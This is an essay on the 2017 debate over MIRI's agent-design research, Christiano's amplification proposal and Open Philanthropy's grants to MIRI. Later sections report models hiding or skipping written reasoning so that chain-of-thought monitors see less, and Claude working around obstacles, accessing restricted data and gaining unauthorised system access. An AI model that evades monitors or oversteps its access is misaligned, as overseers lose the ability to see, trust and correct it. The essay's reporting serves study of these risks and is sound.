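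Christiano accepted the basic point, but he thought his approach was easier to criticise usefully because he was already writing code and pseudocode for it. He expected more discussion to uncover more problems, though he wasn't sure it would uncover more than in MIRI's agenda. Dewey added that the case for Christiano's approach seemed more solid to him than the case for HRAD, even though only Christiano was making it.

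Dai then found evidence in notes that Christiano had added to a March 2016 post. Christiano wrote that it was "not at all clear" that sufficiently robust learning was possible, and that his method for combining many small pieces of thinking was further from existing practice and might not be feasible. Dai took this to mean that Christiano now considered the approach harder than before. This doesn't refute Dewey's 75%, which covered a broader family of methods, but it supports Dai's point that there were serious difficulties most readers had not heard about.

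### Getting beyond human ability

Another commenter objected that a system trained on human approval would be limited by human ability. Christiano answered that a person can spend an hour on a task and then train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI can then spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor to do that in milliseconds, and so on. If the first AI takes 10 milliseconds per answer, it can give 360,000 answers in an hour, which would have taken the person about 180 years of full-time work.

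Each round depends on what Christiano calls capability amplification, splitting hard thinking into steps that humans, or AIs trained on them, can do. Christiano argued that MIRI needed a similar breakdown, but into steps simple enough for a computer, such as one logical deduction or one adjustment to a probability. People can carry out more complicated steps. MIRI would also have to work out every response in advance, although it would then have better reason to trust the result. Christiano therefore thought that a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his, but not necessarily the reverse.

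Dai did not see how. In a theory of ideal agents, a system might search all possible plans for the one that scores highest on its utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. That doesn't help a person in Christiano's scheme, who has no such function and is trying to break down a question. Christiano offered to explain the reduction in more detail, but Dai still found it unclear after Christiano's first attempt. Christiano's claim that the two agendas share problems is more convincing for the opaque hypotheses that both rely on.

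A commenter with a background in machine learning asked whether human reasoning can be amplified safely, since people may be fairly safe because they can't think very fast or remember very much, not because their way of thinking is safe. The commenter also expected errors to build up from one generation of AI to the next. As an illustration, if each of 50 generations had a 98% chance of preserving alignment, and failures were never repaired, the chance that the last one was aligned would be about 36%. Christiano used the image of a crater to suggest that small errors would be corrected along the way. The dispute is largely about whether errors shrink or grow as the system becomes more capable, and nobody had evidence on that in 2017.

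Dai also asked how such a system could compete, since a developer who doesn't care about safety can use powerful but dangerous techniques that human overseers would reject. In Dai's view, HRAD at least offered a chance of drawing the whole field away from opaque designs. Christiano replied that he wanted aligned systems to be competitive but that his approach did not strictly require it, and that a fair comparison would judge both approaches against the same goal. The machine learning commenter thought that both agendas had this problem and that safety would continue to reduce performance a lot, so a careful developer would have to stay ahead of everyone else.

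The same commenter saw HRAD as mainly a way of defining problems. Researchers knew that the standard picture of an agent maximising a reward was incomplete, and the commenter thought MIRI had done the best job of finding out what could go wrong because of the gaps. If so, the two approaches don't really compete, because people training a system on human reasoning would still need the right problem definitions. But the commenter also suggested first training limited AI systems on human reasoning, then using them to make much faster progress on HRAD than MIRI could.

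MIRI's disagreement with Dewey was more fundamental than these objections. Rob Bensinger quoted an earlier summary in which Christiano gave his own approach about a 50-50 chance of working and described MIRI's view of whether it would work as "obviously not". Christiano wanted people to try the easy approaches extensively before rallying behind a very hard one. Bensinger said Soares disagreed that Christiano's approach was the easy one.

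### What developers built instead

Training on human feedback did become standard, and Christiano helped invent the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Dewey was right that learning from people would fit mainstream AI research and apply to advanced systems. But this method rewards answers that people like, regardless of the reasoning that led to them.

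Newer training methods moved further from Dewey's proposal. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, their working in ordinary language, before they answer. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right result, such as code that passes a set of tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI labs had "really started scaling" this kind of training. They didn't say what share of all training it made up, but warned that labs could no longer assume their standard alignment data would work as well as before. So developers were expanding the kind of training Dewey had contrasted with his proposal, in which the reasoning is a by-product of pursuing a result. Competition of the kind Dai described is a plausible reason, though Kutasov and colleagues don't discuss it.

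Kutasov and colleagues' experiments are also the closest thing to a test of Dewey's idea. They put Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by doing something seriously wrong, which it did 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas only reduced this to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. This matched the best results from the earlier examples with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a broader audit.

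This supports Dewey's belief that training on good reasons would generalise better than training on good actions. But by "reasoning", Kutasov and colleagues meant the explanation a user sees, not the model's internal reasoning trace. Claude also wrote and revised the examples using Anthropic's written constitution for its behaviour, so people had approved general principles rather than each step. Kutasov and colleagues also did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged this.

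Other work at Anthropic complicates Christiano's crater analogy. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. Good examples alone may therefore not determine which values a system learns, and a lot may depend on where in the crater it starts. But developers can influence the starting point, and Li and colleagues used these documents to reduce misbehaviour substantially.

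### Can people still see the reasoning?

Dewey's argument depended on people becoming confident that a system really was reasoning in approved ways. Chains of thought seemed to make this easier. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading them for signs that a model intended to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to control what they wrote in their chains of thought.

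By December, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. One is that models have to write out their working to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though UK AISI had no data on how often this happens in ordinary use. In the technical report on the tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Jordan Taylor, Nix Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote that some of the changes had come faster than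 they anticipated.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked the ability to reason without written steps to better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning could increase a model's ability to control its written reasoning. OpenAI called its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they became more intelligent.

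This is a serious problem for Dewey's proposal. People cannot approve steps that a model doesn't write down. If a model can control what it writes, rewarding approved reasoning may teach it to write acceptable steps while reaching its decision some other way. Dewey may still be right that a system that reasoned in approved ways would be aligned, but it has become harder to tell whether a system does.

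### Caution and early warnings

Dewey hoped that uncertain systems would check with people, but in some real cases they have not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form and accessing restricted data. In most cases, Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and thought that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures. But Dewey wanted systems to ask when instructions were unclear. The report is a collection of failures, so it doesn't show how often Claude does check, or whether training aimed directly at caution would work.

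His prediction that informative failures would come early looks much better, since real failures have occurred before any catastrophe. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

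People were slower to notice these early failures than Dewey might have hoped. Anthropic found one case from January 2026 only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Not every early failure has suggested a need for HRAD. Kutasov and colleagues traced the misbehaviour in their dilemmas mainly to gaps in training. Most of the alignment data came from ordinary chats, which had been enough for chatbots but not for models that act through software tools. They improved the results with better data, without needing a new theory of agency. None of this can rule out a treacherous turn, because a system capable of one would look safe beforehand.

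Christiano had become very worried by November 2026. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton presenting human-feedback training as a temporary measure, because it rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping people.

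The warning counts against assuming that current methods will be enough, and Dewey had relied heavily on Christiano's judgement. It is weaker evidence against Dewey's proposal, since labs mostly trained on results and ratings of answers. Christiano had also never been sure of success, and had given his own approach even odds years earlier. Introducing an interview with him in *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said Christiano thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Better grading of models' work would help for the next few generations. After that, the hope was that rapidly improving AI systems would solve the problem themselves, much as the commenter in 2017 had suggested for HRAD.

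## How much money the agenda should get, and what happened next

Open Philanthropy needed more than Dewey's 10% estimate to decide how much to give. The estimate was the chance that HRAD would help if the research matured, but a funder needs to know what difference more money would make. Suppose that doubling MIRI's staff raised the chance of the research maturing from 20% to 30%. By Dewey's estimate, the overall chance that HRAD helps would rise from 2% to 3%. Whether that increase is worth funding depends on what the same money and people could achieve elsewhere.

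In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Dewey therefore considered three more factors. Only field-building value counted against HRAD. He expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's technical grants at that time to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI very well. HRAD had little support among AI researchers, so it would bring in fewer such people. He did not want this to justify funding attractive but unpromising work, and thought a research direction could build the field effectively only if it was among the most promising available.

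The other two factors favoured HRAD. Researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, so if it turned out to matter, Open Philanthropy's support would have made a large difference. MIRI was also ready to use more money, whereas supporting other technical safety work had usually also required a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

Dewey was much more enthusiastic about funding other safety research, but still "excited to support at least some HRAD work". He wanted enough HRAD work to produce evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI, to let other AI researchers find it and perhaps advocate for it, and to give people a reasonable chance of finding out if he had underrated it. MIRI's size in 2017 seemed to him about right for this. He was ambivalent about using money from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, to expand MIRI's HRAD work.

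A limited programme makes sense if it can produce the evidence that would justify a larger one. But Dewey did not know how to get much evidence about the most hopeful case for HRAD, in which advanced AI looks unlike the systems of 2017. Keeping MIRI at its current size would not solve that problem.

A commenter who signed as Eli suspected that Dewey might have called MIRI's size about right even if MIRI had been half or twice as big. Eli suggested ignoring MIRI's headcount and asking how many people should work on a topic with a 10% chance of being instrumental to humanity's survival. Eli put the chance above 10%, but said that even at 10% the answer would be "as many as are available".

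Eli was right that Dewey had not explained how he got from 10% to a particular number of staff. But Dewey's 10% was the chance that the research would help significantly, not that it would decide whether humanity survives, and he thought the same researchers could probably do more good on something else. That is a weaker reason to limit funding, since Open Philanthropy had plenty of money. Another commenter argued that good opportunities in AI safety were so scarce that Good Ventures should pursue every decent one aggressively. They could think of only three reasons for giving MIRI so little: fear of steering researchers in unproductive directions, fear of bad publicity, and internal politics.

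### The grants from 2016 to 2020

In 2016, the year before Dewey's critique, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, mainly because of its unfavourable review of MIRI's research. MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Dewey did a substantial part of it.

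The staff thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose one that would accurately signal their view that MIRI had substantial value but did not merit full funding. They worried about publicity because they thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers dismissive of alignment or afraid of being associated with it. But they did not think MIRI was generally drawing people away from places where those people would do more good.

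They also had reasons to give something. They were unsure of their own assessment, valued MIRI's unusual way of thinking, hoped for better results from a machine learning agenda MIRI had announced that May, and wanted to recognise its early work on explaining the alignment problem. Part of the sum was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review, though Open Philanthropy said this would not have justified the full amount.

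The signal may have affected other donors. Near the end of MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, Soares reported that MIRI's income from other sources that year was about $1 million, compared with the $1.6–2 million it had planned on. He said there could be many reasons, but he would be concerned if donors expected Open Philanthropy to cover MIRI's needs or thought Open Philanthropy wanted them to reduce their support.

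Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the review looked bad for MIRI. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had spent about 100 hours on its agenda, so Lewis argued that if MIRI could not convince him, its chances of convincing the wider AI community were grim. Lewis bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The winner would choose a charity to receive the money.

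Lewis lost the bet. In October 2017, three months after Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and Shulman asked Lewis to send the $1,000 to MIRI. The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 rate, and its total exceeded the $3 million that Open Philanthropy had decided against giving a year earlier.

One of Open Philanthropy's two main reasons was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The outside academics had not seen this work in 2016. Logical induction treats probabilities for mathematical claims as prices in a betting market, and keeps adjusting them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open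 Philanthropy had never found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. It would not normally make such a grant because of one review, but this one strengthened the case it had already made in 2016.

The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI explained in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* that the money was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily.

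This grant is in some tension with Dewey's ambivalence about helping MIRI grow, but it does not contradict his assessment of the research. Open Philanthropy wrote that, on balance, it was still sceptical after hearing its advisors' opinions. It had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which is compatible with Dewey's estimate of 10%. The grant was also for general support, so it was not limited to this research. Dewey had written that he did not know how many strong advocates would change his mind, and that it would depend on who they were. The reviewer was the kind of advocate he had found missing. But Dewey mainly doubted that people could apply the mathematics to real AI systems, and a favourable opinion of the mathematics does not resolve that doubt.

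In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, including a top-up that November. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the basic pros and cons of funding MIRI had not changed much, but a committee now set the amount by combining its members' judgements. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7,703,750. Its four general grants to MIRI totalled about $14.6 million, and it gave a further $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work.

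### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI grew well beyond the size Dewey had thought was about right. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, nearly four times its 2016 budget. By then its largest project was a different line of research, which a MIRI employee later described as an ambitious attempt that produced essentially nothing. MIRI had also started keeping much of its new work private because it feared speeding up dangerous AI. Dewey had hoped outsiders would discover and support MIRI's research, and keeping work private made that harder, although the agent foundations researchers continued to publish.

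MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and moved towards communications and governance in 2023. MIRI (2024) explained in an end-of-year update that its own and the field's alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend frontier AI research.

MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics. In a strategy update that January, MIRI (2024) wrote that ChatGPT and other developments had made the public and policymakers much more willing to discuss extinction risk. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such AI far better. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI called public communication and policy change its "new top priority".

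David Manheim, Issa Rice's co-author on the paper about arguments for HRAD, gave a similar explanation in 2025. He compared MIRI's researchers to someone studying high-school physics in the hope of building rockets one day. They wanted to design reliable agents eventually, but first had to find out what they did not know. He said they gave up largely because this was very slow and everyone was very wrong about the basics, so they did not expect to finish before systems based on large language models became too powerful.

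MIRI's change of direction was not an endorsement of Dewey's alternative, since MIRI thought the rest of the field was also too slow. It also does not test his 10% estimate, because HRAD never reached the maturity that the estimate assumed. It does bear on his funding argument. In 2017 Dewey understood that MIRI could do more HRAD work with more money. But MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2024, because it had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had reduced its research plans. By then, a lack of money was not limiting its research.

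Agent foundations continues on a smaller scale. MIRI still does a little technical alignment research, and independent researchers and small groups work on related questions, such as how to describe an agent composed of other agents. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which studies this question, wrote in 2026 that the group had struggled to keep people and attract funding. The field's boundaries have also loosened. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who now works on agent foundations, includes in the field some research on multi-agent game theory and on describing agents with causal graphs.

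### Ngo's criticism

In August 2026, Ngo argued that Open Philanthropy had made a serious mistake in how it divided its money. He made the criticism in the first post of a five-part history of alignment on the forum LessWrong. Karnofsky had first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and dismissed them for years, partly because few impressive people endorsed MIRI. He changed his mind after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* won over some prestigious figures. In Ngo's view, Karnofsky then repeated the error by sending most of the money to prestigious institutions. MIRI had recognised the danger long before those institutions did, which Ngo took as strong evidence that it understood the problem deeply. He wrote that any reasonable funder willing to take risks on unusual ideas would have given MIRI more money than it could use.

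Ngo compared the grants:

| Year | MIRI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | $500,000 | About twice as much to the Future of Life Institute and ten times as much to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | Almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI |

MIRI received less than 10% of Open Philanthropy's 2017 total. OpenAI received $30 million, eight times as much as MIRI, and Karnofsky got a seat on its board. The grant looked minor next to the billion dollars OpenAI's backers had pledged, but Ngo cites a report that they donated only $133 million. If that figure is right, Open Philanthropy provided over a fifth of all the charitable money OpenAI ever received.

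Ngo accuses Dewey of rationalising this pattern. He quotes Dewey's remark that HRAD "has not gained much support among AI researchers", and concludes that Dewey was deferring to the research taste of people who did not yet take the risk from advanced AI seriously. Dewey judged that MIRI was about the right size, which then left it a small niche in a field that was growing very fast. Ngo believes that Open Philanthropy's money, and the ideas of people close to it such as Christiano and Amodei, shaped what people now mean by alignment. Without their association with OpenAI, he argues, the field could more easily have rejected OpenAI's approach to safety.

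He acknowledges that readers might think he is promoting his own field. He adds that he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations during his first five years in AI safety and took it up only about two years before writing the post.

### Does the charge fit Dewey's post?

The remark that Ngo quotes comes from Dewey's paragraph on field-building and is mainly about recruitment. Anyone trying to bring machine learning researchers into AI safety needs to know what interests those researchers, including the ones who have never thought about the risks. A recruiter can use that information without accepting the researchers' judgement of which research is good.

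Ngo's charge applies better to another part of the post, where Dewey treated the lack of advocates as evidence against HRAD itself. But there he relied most on Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, who he thought had a "genuine understanding of the importance of alignment". He also thought highly of MIRI's decision theory, which shows that he did not always defer to a profession. And he had separate reasons to prefer other work, because he had doubts about applying HRAD and favored training systems on human reasoning.

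A more serious problem is that Open Philanthropy relied so heavily on a few connected people. Wei Dai pointed out in 2017 that two of the four advisors who assessed MIRI worked at OpenAI. Dai could find no sign that Open Philanthropy had consulted similarly sceptical advisors, such as HRAD researchers, before its grant to OpenAI. A participant who defended that grant agreed that its public explanation did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy. Ngo adds that Christiano and Amodei lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of these connections. They do not show that the advisors were wrong about MIRI, and Christiano was the most favourable of them, but an independent panel's verdict would have been more convincing.

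Ngo is right that MIRI shrank relative to the field, but MIRI could have used only so much more money. Soares told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending time on fundraising. MIRI wanted a further $5 million for prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, and would put anything beyond its budget and reserves into them. Open Philanthropy could therefore have roughly doubled MIRI's budget in 2016, but could not simply have sent it the $30 million that went to OpenAI.

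More money might still have helped if it had come earlier or gone to more people. Yudkowsky later called it "a huge, huge mistake" that funders had not spent more on alignment while it was small and unproven, and said that later money could not repair the damage. Ngo was not sure which years or funders Yudkowsky meant. Funders could also have paid for agent foundations research at universities, where it might have gained some of the academic support that Dewey found missing. But he gave them little reason to do that, because he favoured subjects that AI researchers already liked.

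### The replies to Ngo

Most of Ngo's critics in the comments argued about MIRI and its research, not about Dewey. Wei Dai objected that Ngo described Karnofsky's mistakes at length and left out MIRI's. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team of its own, and Dai argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for that attempt. When asked for evidence that the plan was still in place in 2016, Dai cited statements from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction until much later, and a former MIRI researcher's account of recruitment for a serious push towards general AI. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, since it called for understanding agency before building anything.

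Dai's evidence is indirect, and it conflicts with Manheim's account of reliable agent design as a distant goal. But Ngo seems to have accepted at least part of Dai's point. In his next post, *What just happened?*, he wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had been trying to build a general AI based on agent foundations.

Another commenter thought events had thoroughly vindicated Christiano and Amodei's view of AI. Ngo agreed that they had been right to expect rapid progress without fundamental new ideas about intelligence, but denied that this made their research strategy right. He thought that work they and others justified as alignment research, including training on human feedback, mostly made AI more capable.

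Other commenters doubted that agent foundations could have done better. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a physics-like theory. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. Like Dewey's list of successful basic scientists, the comparison leaves out failed attempts. An early contributor to the work on programs that cooperate by reading each other's source code also disagreed with Ngo. The contributor loved agent foundations as mathematics and philosophy, but saw little connection to aligning the AI systems that companies were building.

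Ngo hopes to create that connection. He argues that both MIRI and Christiano treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned AI from scratch. In his view, they overlooked that developers could build a neural network without this understanding and use it later to align the network. This would avoid having to persuade the whole field to change its methods, which was one of the least plausible parts of MIRI's case in 2017. But it would require a theory of agents that applies to trained neural networks, and Dewey had doubted from the start that HRAD would provide one.
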